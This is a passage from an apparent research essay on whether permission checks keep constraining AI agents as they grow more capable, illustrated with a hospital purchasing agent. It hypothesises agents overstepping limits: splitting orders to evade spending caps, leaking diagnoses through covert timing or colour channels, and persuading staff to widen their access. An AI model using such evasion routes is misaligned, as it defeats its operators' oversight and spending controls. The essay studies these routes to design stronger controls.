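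Accuracy suffers most in small groups. The usual method for a total is to add random noise whose average size is the largest difference one person could make to the total, divided by epsilon. If salaries can range from zero to 200,000 dollars, an epsilon of 0.1 requires noise of about 2 million dollars. That makes the pharmacy's total of 960,000 useless. For a health service with 12,000 staff and a payroll of 960 million, the same noise adds an error of about 0.2%.

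Differential privacy protects individual records but still allows general facts to be discovered. If a private study of the whole health service finds that first-year pharmacists nearly always earn about 70,000 dollars, anyone who knows that the new pharmacist is in her first year can guess her pay. Leaving her out of the study would not have prevented this. The bound is also weaker when records depend on each other. If all 12 staff were on the same pay grade, changing its rate would alter all 12 records, and one answer at epsilon 0.1 could raise a belief from 0.5 to about 0.77.

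The method can't be used for most of what an agent reads. The purchasing agent needs the exact number of boxes of gloves left (14), because a noisy figure could lead it to order too few. It also needs an exact count of the tins of infant formula in the same table.

### What language models infer from text

A payroll database has a fixed list of fields, so a designer can try to work out which fields reveal others. It is much harder to foresee what a set of remarks in free text will imply together. Developers face this difficulty when they try to keep a dangerous fact out of a language model by deleting documents that state it.

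Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a fact that no single training document contained. They gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 5,045 statements about each one. Each statement gave the distance or direction between the renamed city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not simply pick a near neighbour, and the researchers deliberately added some error to the distances.

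After this training, the researchers asked the model which city "City 50337" was. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model could not reason in writing before answering. Averaged over ten training runs, it named the correct city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical food of the place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, so the training data contained far more information than was needed to locate the city. Even so, it is surprising that a model trained only to predict distances and directions could then name it.

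An auditor would have had little chance of noticing this, because every document in the training data was harmless when read alone and the model never wrote down a chain of deduction that a monitor could have read.

Other tasks gave weaker results. Models trained on the outputs of an unnamed mixture of two arithmetic functions identified the functions more often than chance, but did poorly in absolute terms. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, but they thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences needed in situations that matter for safety. The Paris test was also easier than recovering dangerous knowledge, because the model already knew a great deal about the city and only had to connect a new label to it. If developers had removed a laboratory method from the training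 data, the model would have no existing knowledge of it to draw on.

More recent work has tested whether AI can infer people's withheld identities from real text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal links. The researchers gave the summary to an agent with web search and asked it who the person was. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

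Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which 125 scientists discussed their use of AI. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The team had to check the names by hand and judged nine to be right, but can't be certain of them.

An agent that searches the web collects new data as it works, so these results reflect both better reasoning and more reading. A second experiment separates the two more cleanly by not allowing web search. Each method had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows the share of profiles each method matched correctly when the researchers set it so that 90% or 99% of its proposed matches were right.

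| Method | Matched, when 90% of proposals are right | Matched, when 99% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing listed attributes, such as employers and cities | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Searching for similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The search, then a model with low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| The search, then a model with high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning about the candidates raised the success rate tenfold at the stricter standard, although the pool of accounts was the same. The last two rows are the closest to a pure test of internal growth, because they differ only in how much the final model reasoned before it accepted or rejected a match. The extra reasoning made no difference at the looser standard, but it helped at the stricter one, where the attacker wanted to be almost sure of a match.

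These success rates are probably higher than they would be for the average anonymous account. As Lermen and colleagues point out, people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and in the matching experiment every profile had a true match in the pool. But OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.2, which made the final decision here. The researchers don't think the models saw clues that a skilled investigator would miss. The models did lower the cost, since few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on each of 338 strangers.

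Restricting the text still helped. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each person's posts into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles. With the method set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of the people whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. People who mention many films may be easier to recognise for other reasons, but the gap is large enough to suggest that less text means far fewer identifications. So an operator who limits what an agent reads does reduce what it can work out, but can't tell by how much from the list of permitted sources.

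### Reasoning without experiments

In all these cases, the answer was scattered across the permitted data. An older dispute is about how much a very intelligent system could work out from data that seem to contain almost no information.

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a reasoner can work out a great deal from very little data. In his story, a civilisation of people much cleverer than us lives inside a simulation and occasionally receives a picture from the slow-thinking beings who run it. The simulated people work out the physics of the universe outside from a handful of these pictures. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not prefer it to Newton's theory at that point.

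The writer Kevin Kelly replied to this general way of thinking the same year in *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how to stop ageing just by thinking about it, because the existing observations don't settle how cells age. Someone has to run experiments, and those have to wait for cells to grow. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a later critique on the forum LessWrong by the blogger titotal, took up the webcam example itself and argued that a few frames fit too many other explanations, many of them simpler.

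The critics seem right about the apple. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's law by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories differ by roughly a nanometre, far less than a webcam can detect. If the frames would look the same under both theories, no calculation on them can show which is true. The bound in differential privacy rests on the same reasoning, except that deliberate noise hides the difference there, rather than the camera's limits. A reasoner could still prefer one theory because it is simpler or more elegant, but that preference would come from its own assumptions.

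Yudkowsky's narrower claim still holds. Thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hard part, and a reasoner that has it in mind knows which observation to make next. Einstein had few new measurements and relied largely on facts that physicists had known for decades, including a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had described in 1859. So a system that can read the scientific literature but can't run experiments might still make discoveries by combining some of the many existing results that nobody has put together.

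Some modern evidence supports a position in between. On ARC Prize's puzzle games, better reasoning reduced the number of moves GPT-6 Astra needed, but the model still had to make some moves to learn the rules. This matters for action permissions because an experiment is usually an external act. To find out the lowest price a supplier would accept, the purchasing agent has to email the supplier, and the hospital can refuse to let it send the email. To the extent that Kelly is right, limiting an AI's actions also slows its learning.

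Some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, argues that a system that has never met a human language could not guess the words of one, because it would have no basis for producing a dictionary of Chinese rather than of English or Klingon. Words are historically contingent, meaning that they could easily have been different had history gone differently. Drexler believes that most of the content of biology is contingent too, and that chemistry depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. A powerful enough system could, however, rebuild much of mathematics and logic with no data. On this basis, Drexler proposes controlling what an AI knows by rationing the information it receives.

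A contingent fact is safe from inference only if the system has seen nothing that depends on it. Someone who has never seen any Chinese can't deduce its vocabulary, but could reconstruct much of it from enough Chinese text. Drexler expects the limits of inference to be clear in some fields, but says they may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" for informal knowledge of the world. He also warns that the tasks people give a system can carry information about seemingly unrelated matters.

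The hospital's allowlist is based on informal knowledge of the world. The hospital can be fairly confident that the agent can't deduce a patient's name from stock levels, because stock levels don't depend on the name. Listing all the diagnoses that they do reveal would be much harder, and the list would probably be longer for an agent that knew more medicine.

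## How does greater understanding change what permitted actions achieve?

Inferring a diagnosis from stock levels gives an agent information, but what it can do with that information depends on its permissions and on how skilfully it uses them.

### The attainable maximum

The literature on agents has no standard notation for separating permissions from skill, so the definitions below are new, though they use only ordinary decision theory.

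Let A be the set of permitted actions. A policy p is a complete rule for choosing among them, given everything the agent has seen. Take any effect that someone could measure, such as the dollars the agent spends in a week or the probability that it leaks a diagnosis. V(p, A) is the average size of that effect under policy p. V*(A), the attainable maximum, is the largest value that any policy could achieve with the same actions, however well informed the policy is:

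V*(A) = the maximum of V(p, A) over all policies p, so V(p, A) ≤ V*(A).

Longer reasoning, better notes or a new model changes the agent's policy, p, while an edit to the allowlist changes the set of permitted actions, A. A change to p can therefore raise V(p, A) towards V*(A), the most that any policy could achieve with those actions, but it can't change V*(A). A test of the purchasing agent measures V(p, A) for the agent's current policy. If the agent is going to become more capable, the hospital's safety depends on V*(A).

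Greater understanding can reduce some harms, since a more capable buying agent makes fewer mistakes. Harm tends to rise with understanding when the harm helps the agent do its job or is a side effect of doing the job very well. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) describes a designer who expects an AI to accomplish a task in one way, but the AI becomes clever enough to find a different and disastrous way. To check for this risk, Garrabrant suggests asking what would happen if the AI maximised whatever it is optimising for.

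V*(A) depends on the outside world as well as on the list. If an approved supplier starts selling controlled drugs, the purchasing agent can do more harm even though nobody has changed its permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same.

Any real system may also be unable to achieve the maximum, V*(A). A perfectly informed policy would time the hospital's orders around next winter's storms, but *The Power of Intelligence* argues from chaos theory that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can soon make much larger motions unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence can remove this uncertainty. An operator who plans for V*(A) will therefore sometimes withhold a useful permission to prevent something that no agent could do.

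Two earlier ideas are close to this one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats capability as the limit on what a system can achieve, and says that how close the system gets to that limit depends partly on its "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. This is compatible with treating permissions as the limit, because an agent needs both skill and access. *Omni test* sets a stricter standard than V*(A). It asks whether an AI would avoid catastrophe even if it knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly, whereas V*(A) grants the knowledge but leaves the permissions in place. By that stricter standard, the first defence is a design that doesn't search for ways to do harm, and barriers around the AI are the second.

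### Ten presses

Suppose an agent may press left or right ten times in each run. Exactly one of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences ends in a harmful state. The measured effect is the probability of reaching that state. V*(A) is 1 because a policy that follows that sequence reaches the state every time.

An agent that presses at random reaches the state once in 1,024 runs on average. The chance that 100 test runs all miss it is (1,023/1,024)^100, or about 91%. If the agent works out seven of the correct presses, it has only three left to guess, which leaves eight possibilities.

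| Presses the agent has inferred | Chance of reaching the state in one run | Chance that 100 test runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 91% |
| 3 | 1 in 128 | 46% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 4% |
| 7 | 1 in 8 | About 1 in 630,000 |
| 10 | Certain | None |

The permission check allows the same two keys throughout, but each press the agent infers doubles its chance of success. The first five raise it from 0.1% to only 3%, and the next five raise it to 100%.

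A hundred clean runs are fairly weak evidence even about the agent that took the test, because they rule out only failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. A tester who watched the random agent would need about 3,070 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful state once. A tester who ignored the agent and tried every sequence in turn would certainly find it within 1,024 runs, because this tests the permissions themselves. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that benchmarks for real agents examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did, since a normal run can leave excessive access unused.

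Trying everything is practical only when there are few options. Choosing between two buttons a hundred times allows about 10^30 sequences. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^300 possible 100-word emails, most of them nonsense.

Whether the agent can learn the sequence depends on what it can observe. If the keys click after each correct press, an agent with a memory will know the whole sequence after at most ten failed runs. If nothing it can observe depends on the sequence, it can only keep guessing, as with a random encryption key. The example also assumes that the agent is looking for the harmful state or something beyond it. An agent that wanted to avoid the state would need to know only one of the ten presses, because pressing the opposite key at that point would keep it safe every time.

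### Permitted orders that add up

In practice, the hospital is more likely to have a problem with a large total than with a secret sequence. Suppose a ward manager worried about flu season asks the purchasing agent for $19,600 worth of gloves. Last year's model requests a single order, and the check refuses it because it exceeds the $500 limit. This year's model infers that the limit applies to each order and places 40 orders of $490. All of them pass, so the agent does what the manager asked, and the hospital spends $19,600 through a permission it considered small.

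The gap between V(p, A) and V*(A) can be wide even when no agent is especially clever. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. The company can tolerate 250,000 dollars of exposure in a trading day, and the agents ordinarily stay well below that. Then a shared trigger, such as a price alert, prompts them all to buy at once. Because each order is checked separately, their total exposure reaches about 600,000 dollars, 2.4 times the limit. If each agent had placed a single order of the maximum size, the total would have been 2.5 million dollars. Even a test that included the price alert would therefore have revealed less than a quarter of the exposure the permissions allowed.

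The obvious fix is to give the agent a cumulative budget. *AGATE* (2026) describes a permission check that compares each request with the most the agent may spend on one call and with its remaining balance. The check deducts the money when it approves the request, before the tool runs. With a weekly budget of 2,000 dollars, the purchasing agent could place four orders of 490 dollars, and the check would refuse the fifth. The budget lowers V*(A) itself, so it works however the agent splits an order, including in ways the hospital has never thought of.

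A budget has to cover every agent that can spend from it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items, one more than the first agent was allowed. The remedy is a shared record that checks the balance and reserves part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item. If an order times out, the system should keep its reservation until somebody finds out whether the order went through.

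*Concordat* (2026) describes software for coordinating agents. When one agent delegates to another, the software takes the second agent's budget out of the first's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 500 dollars could have handed over minus 300 and been left with 800. The developers have fixed this, but a more capable agent would be more likely to find mistakes of this kind.

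Even a sound budget "bounds how many calls happen, not which ones" (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, 2026). In one of the paper's cases, an attacker's hidden instruction makes the agent send a message that uses up the budget, so the check refuses the reply the agent was supposed to send.

### Combinations of different acts

Different kinds of permitted actions can also combine to do something nobody meant to permit. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email can leak the documents without breaking either rule. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking each request against the session's history and refusing any that would complete a prohibited combination. For instance, the hospital might forbid the agent to email a supplier after it has read the stock of infant formula in the same session.

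Muruaga's test of this design inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the model had already been tricked. In AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and attacks, the success rate of attempts to steal data fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. Because the attack always goes ahead, a more gullible or more devious model would have got the same result. This makes the test a better guide to V*(A) than an ordinary trial, but it covers only the attacks in the benchmark. The checks also reduced the agents' success at their legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

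The guarantee Muruaga proves applies only to combinations on a list, and only if the list is complete. It also covers only one session at a time and assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. An agent that keeps notes between jobs makes that assumption less plausible, because it could read the stock on Monday, save its conclusions, and email the supplier on Tuesday.

Completing the list is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 100 tools has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Checking the pairs is not enough, since three acts can be harmful together even when no two of them are. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) uses a very small example to prove a related result, that two agents that are safe separately can reach a forbidden goal together. The idea is old, as Spera acknowledges, and the method is the subject of a provisional patent,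 so the paper's broader claims deserve some caution. Its point about components is still sound. If the hospital approves a purchasing agent and a scheduling agent one at a time, it has not established that they are safe together.

Another approach is to check for the harmful state itself. In the example of the ten presses, software could refuse any press that would produce that state. The hospital could refuse any order that would take its stock of gloves above 90 days' supply, whether the agent reached that limit through one order, 40 orders or a colleague's order. This requires much less foresight than a rule about sequences, because someone has to anticipate the harmful state but not the routes to it. The software also has to recognise the state before the act takes effect, which is easy for a count of boxes and much harder for a supplier's opinion.

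### What a message can achieve

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how much a message's effect depends on who sends it.

In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows each group's effect relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

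| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to 1,000 pounds. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

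Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about understanding than the headline result suggests. The comparison between the human groups is more useful, because they differed in skill but had the same chat window and turn limit. The debaters moved opinion nearly twice as far as the random workers did.

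The result also suggests that a hospital could make its purchasing agent less persuasive by limiting it to short emails, sent slowly. In the experiment, similar limits brought the AI down to the level of the best-coached debaters, which is still high for a purchasing agent. Nobody knows how much these limits reduce V*(A), because a later model might do more with the same 50 words. A form with only item and quantity fields would reduce V*(A) much further because it leaves almost no room for persuasion, but the agent could no longer ask an unexpected question.

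People give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, so the last experiment used real money. Participants received a one-pound bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

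The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the policy experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for politics but less for purchasing, where a supplier who agrees to a contract may be bound by it long after the argument has stopped persuading them.

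There are other reasons not to apply the numbers to a hospital. The participants were paid volunteers, talking by text to strangers about matters in which they had little or nothing at stake. A supplier's sales manager has a profit margin to protect and negotiates for a living, and the study did not test experienced negotiators. The study still shows that one permission can have very different effects depending on who uses it, and that current AI systems are already at the upper end of the range in at least one setting.

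Screening the messages for honesty would be difficult. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost no more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. The hospital could ask an employee to approve each email, but the employee would be reading text from the same persuasive system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further access. If the purchasing agent can talk a manager into raising its limit to 5,000 dollars, V*(A) has to include what the agent could do with the higher limit. This difference between permission and authority is largest for an agent that talks to people with wider permissions than its own.

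### Foreseeing the harmful state

Budgets, rules about combinations and checks on states all work by lowering V*(A) for a particular effect, so somebody has to think of that effect first. That is difficult if the agent is cognitively uncontainable relative to us, which means that we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so can't predict sharply what it can and can't do (Yudkowsky 2015, *Cognitive uncontainability*).

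The standard example is chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. A novice therefore can't foresee how a strong program will win, which makes the program uncontainable within the game. But the novice can be quite sure that the program won't reach out and upset the board, so it is containable outside the game. This containability favours action permissions, since a chess program that can output only legal moves has very few permitted actions.

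An agent that is less competent than a person overall may still surprise us by searching among options that people rarely consider. In the strong form of this problem, the agent relies on facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. A reviewer in that position could approve every step of a plan without knowing what it was for.

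Suppose the hospital adopts all the measures above, with a budget of 2,000 dollars a week, a ban on emailing suppliers after reading sensitive stock, and a ceiling of 90 days' supply. The agent learns that a cheap test reagent is about to become scarce and buys 80 days' worth. The purchase is excellent for the hospital, but it causes a clinic across town to run out. Nobody at the hospital had considered that the agent could affect a neighbour's stock. A weaker agent with the same permissions would have learned of the coming scarcity too late to make the purchase that left the clinic short.

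Yudkowsky thinks cases like this are typical. *Real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that aren't in the rules, including bribing or drugging the opponent and moving the pieces while they look away. It proposes assuming that any superintelligence with more than the most restricted options has at least a one in three chance of being uncontainable. The figure was chosen to make "almost all" and "might be" more definite, not calculated. Most of the tricks require hands, money or a network connection, so an allowlist would block many of them. The reagent case is harder to block, because the agent uses only the permission the hospital meant it to have.

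Very narrow settings are an exception. People can work out perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so even a perfect opponent can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. *Vingean uncertainty* says we may already know the best possible play in any domain that is extremely simple and sufficiently closed. In such a domain, people can calculate V*(A) directly, as with the ten presses, instead of relying on imagination.

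For richer settings, *Omni test* recommends "conservative planning", in which users approve kinds of plan instead of prohibiting bad ones. The agent may not use new options it discovers until its users approve them. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for allowlists to whole plans. The hospital could approve the pattern of reading the stock, comparing two catalogues and placing one order for about a month's supply. That would prevent both the 40 small orders and the 80 days of reagent, even though nobody had thought to forbid either. It would also stop the agent from stocking up before a real shortage unless a person agreed in time. Somebody would also have to decide how far a new plan may differ from an approved one before it needs its own approval.

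## What do permissions guarantee however capable the system becomes?

Advocates of least privilege can fairly reply that a well-built permission check never relied on the program being unintelligent. The hospital's check on a 640-dollar order only compares two numbers, and security engineers have assumed for decades that an attacker may control the program making the request. Some permission guarantees therefore hold for an agent of any capability, but others depend on how people and other programs respond to what the agent does.

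### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover the operations it may perform on objects it can reach directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through others. In their example, Alice and Bob use the same Unix computer. Alice may read the file /etc/passwd, which lists the computer's accounts, but Bob may not. If Alice copies the text into messages to Bob, he can read it, although nobody has broken a rule and his permissions haven't changed. He has authority to read the file because Alice may open it, may write to him, and is willing to pass it on.

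Authority can therefore change while permissions stay fixed. Alan Karp gives an example in the mailing-list discussion that begins with Nicol's *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but the server shows its contents to anyone who visits the site. Somebody who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that your authority changes whenever the object you call changes its behaviour. The purchasing agent would gain authority this way if a supplier's order desk began to accept new delivery addresses by email.

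Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "least privilege" means the least permission or the least authority, and they use two Unix commands to show why the difference matters. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names, which it has to look up itself, so it needs access to every file the user might have named. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens the two files first and passes the program a reference to each. Both commands copy one file to another, but the second program could do so with access to only those two files. Similarly, the hospital can give its agent either a login to the whole ordering account or an object capability that places orders with one supplier.

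### Two kinds of bound

An analyst can calculate an upper limit on how much authority Bob will end up with. Nobody can predict the actual amount in general, because it depends on what everyone around him does. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to calculate the limit.

An arrangement-only bound uses only the pattern of permissions. The analyst draws a point for each program, person and object, adds an arrow for each permission, and looks for a path between Bob and the file. If there is no path, Bob can never affect the file or learn its contents. If there is one, he might be able to. This method in effect assumes that every program is hostile and will pass on whatever it can, so the bound holds however intelligent the programs are. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a pocket calculator, in the days before wireless, from a manufacturer you didn't trust. You could still safely enter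 your financial data, because no wires came out of it.

A partly behavioural bound also takes into account what some of the programs do. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a third object, Carol, and end the loan later. In a design from 1974, she gives Bob a reference to a small forwarding program that passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. The program holds a reference to Carol and could give it to Bob permanently, so a bound based on the arrangement alone can't rule out Bob keeping his access. Anyone who reads the program's few lines of code can see that it never gives Bob that reference.

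Several researchers had declared useful policies impossible because they ignored how programs behave. One such policy lets a program with "secret" clearance send data to a program with "top secret" clearance but blocks all traffic the other way. Critics argued that object capabilities could not enforce it, because the channel between the two programs might carry a reference that let data flow back. Miller and Shapiro replied with a channel that passes only whole numbers, in one direction. The critics' objection holds only if the channel's code is unknown. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later formally defined permission, authority and their bounds for a small programming language.

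Miller and Shapiro recommend the arrangement-only bound for possible adversaries and the behavioural bound for programs whose workings Alice has reason to trust. For an operator who doesn't know how capable an agent will become, the agent belongs with the possible adversaries. It is harder to decide which bound to use for everyone the agent can reach.

### When the path runs through a person

Miller and Shapiro wrote about ordinary programs, which don't change their behaviour in response to persuasive messages. Applying their bounds to AI agents goes beyond their paper, but seems to follow from it fairly directly.

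The purchasing agent may email approved suppliers and replies to the ward managers who give it tasks. A sales manager at a supplier can offer discounts, change contract terms and telephone the hospital's finance director. A ward manager can ask the IT department to raise the agent's spending limit. If the analyst treats all these people as hostile, the agent's authority includes everything they could do themselves or bring about through people they know, which soon covers most of the hospital. This limit on the agent's authority is correct however intelligent the agent is, but it is far too loose to help anyone decide whether to permit the email.

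In practice, the hospital relies on a behavioural bound, probably an unwritten one. It expects that a sales manager won't rewrite a contract because of one email, and that IT won't raise the limit without a signature. Those expectations are based on the emails people have received so far. A more capable agent may find a message that gets a different response, as the persuasion experiments suggest, and the bound would then fail even though no permission had changed. General-purpose programs raise a similar problem, because a web browser, a spreadsheet that runs macros or a second language model can respond to input in more ways than its owner could list.

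Not every behavioural bound weakens like this. Alice's forwarding program treats every message the same way, however cleverly it is written. Whether a bound weakens depends on whether the receiver's response is simple enough for somebody to check it for every possible input.

| What the agent does | Who or what receives it | Limit if the receiver is hostile | Limit if the receiver behaves as expected | Does the second limit weaken as the agent learns? |
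|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a stock level | A read-only query program | Anything the program can reach | One number comes back | Only if the program has a flaw the agent can find |
| Places an order on a form | The ordering system | Anything the ordering system can reach | An order under 500 dollars from an approved supplier | Only if the form has a flaw the agent can find |
| Emails a supplier | A sales manager | Anything the sales manager can do | A quote or a polite refusal | Yes |
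| Replies to a ward manager | The ward manager | Anything the manager can do or request | The manager reads the answer | Yes |

### What a check can enforce while the agent runs

A permission check receives each step the agent is about to take and either allows or blocks it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. The mechanism has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

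Call one complete sequence of steps a run. Schneider defines a policy as a test on the set of all the runs that a program could produce. A run-time check can enforce it only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. The set passes exactly when each run in it passes a test of its own, with no need to compare one run with another.
2. Once the steps so far have failed that test, no later step can put things right.
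3. Any run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions "safety properties". Roughly, a safety property requires that some definite bad thing never happens. One example is "No order above 500 dollars". Another is the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Schneider represents this rule as a machine with two states. The machine starts in the first state and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the machine cannot continue.

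None of this depends on how the program chooses its steps, so a check that enforces a safety property does so however capable the program is. If the hospital runs three checks in a row, the agent can do only what all three allow, and adding a fourth can't undo the others.

Harm by omission falls outside the theorem. A check can prevent the agent from ordering too many gloves, but it can't make the agent order enough. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A check can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but a check still can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. For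 example, the hospital's software can refuse an order, but it can only record the wards using up their gloves.

The guarantee also doesn't cover information flow. Suppose the hospital doesn't want a supplier to learn whether any baby on a ward has phenylketonuria, and on Tuesday the agent orders blue gloves. The supplier learns nothing if the agent would have ordered blue gloves anyway. But if it would have ordered white ones had there been no such baby, anyone who knows the code can infer the diagnosis from the colour. The order is the same in both cases, so the check could only tell them apart by comparing this run with runs that didn't happen, which it has no access to.

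A check can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, but that rule also blocks a good deal of harmless activity. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent never combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside within one session. Each of the three counts toward this limit from the moment the agent gains access to it until the operator discards the session's context, since the agent may remember what it read after losing permission to read it. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the rule would also block legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

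Even the strict rule covers only the channels that somebody has listed. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the designer has to find every one. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the extreme form of this problem, imagining a customer who runs an untrusted service on confidential data and wants to be sure the service can't leak it. Even a service that can't send messages might signal the data by varying how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could pick up the signal by measuring how much its own work slowed down. Lampson called such routes covert channels, which Miller and Shapiro set aside.

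The purchasing agent has a channel for sending messages in the timing of its orders. An eight-hour working day has 480 minutes, so the minute at which an order arrives could convey one of 480 messages agreed in advance. The hospital can close this channel by holding all orders until noon, and the agent could not reopen it however intelligent it became, but somebody has to think of the channel first.

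### Predicting how permissions spread

So far the list of permissions has stayed fixed, but on many systems users and programs can pass permissions to one another. An operator then needs to work out where those permissions could end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled this with a table that has a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell holds rights, such as "read" or "own". A command can change the table only if certain rights are already in it. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

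They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands. Their proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The rows stand for cells of the machine's memory tape, the rights for the symbols written there, and a chosen right escapes exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it reaches that state, none can determine for every table whether the right escapes. The question is answerable in principle for real computers, because their memory is limited, but the calculation would probably still take far too long in bad cases.

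Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result leaves engineers free to settle the question for a particular system or class of systems, and they gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. They called such systems unrealistic, however, and Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in a proof about how hard this restricted case is. Miller and Shapiro say the 1976 paper showed only that designers can easily write rules that make the calculation impossible, and complain that readers take it to mean the calculation is never possible. They cite at least three systems for which other researchers have proved the question decidable. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder produced the first of these proofs in 1976, for a system where the time needed to answer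 grows only in proportion to the system's size.

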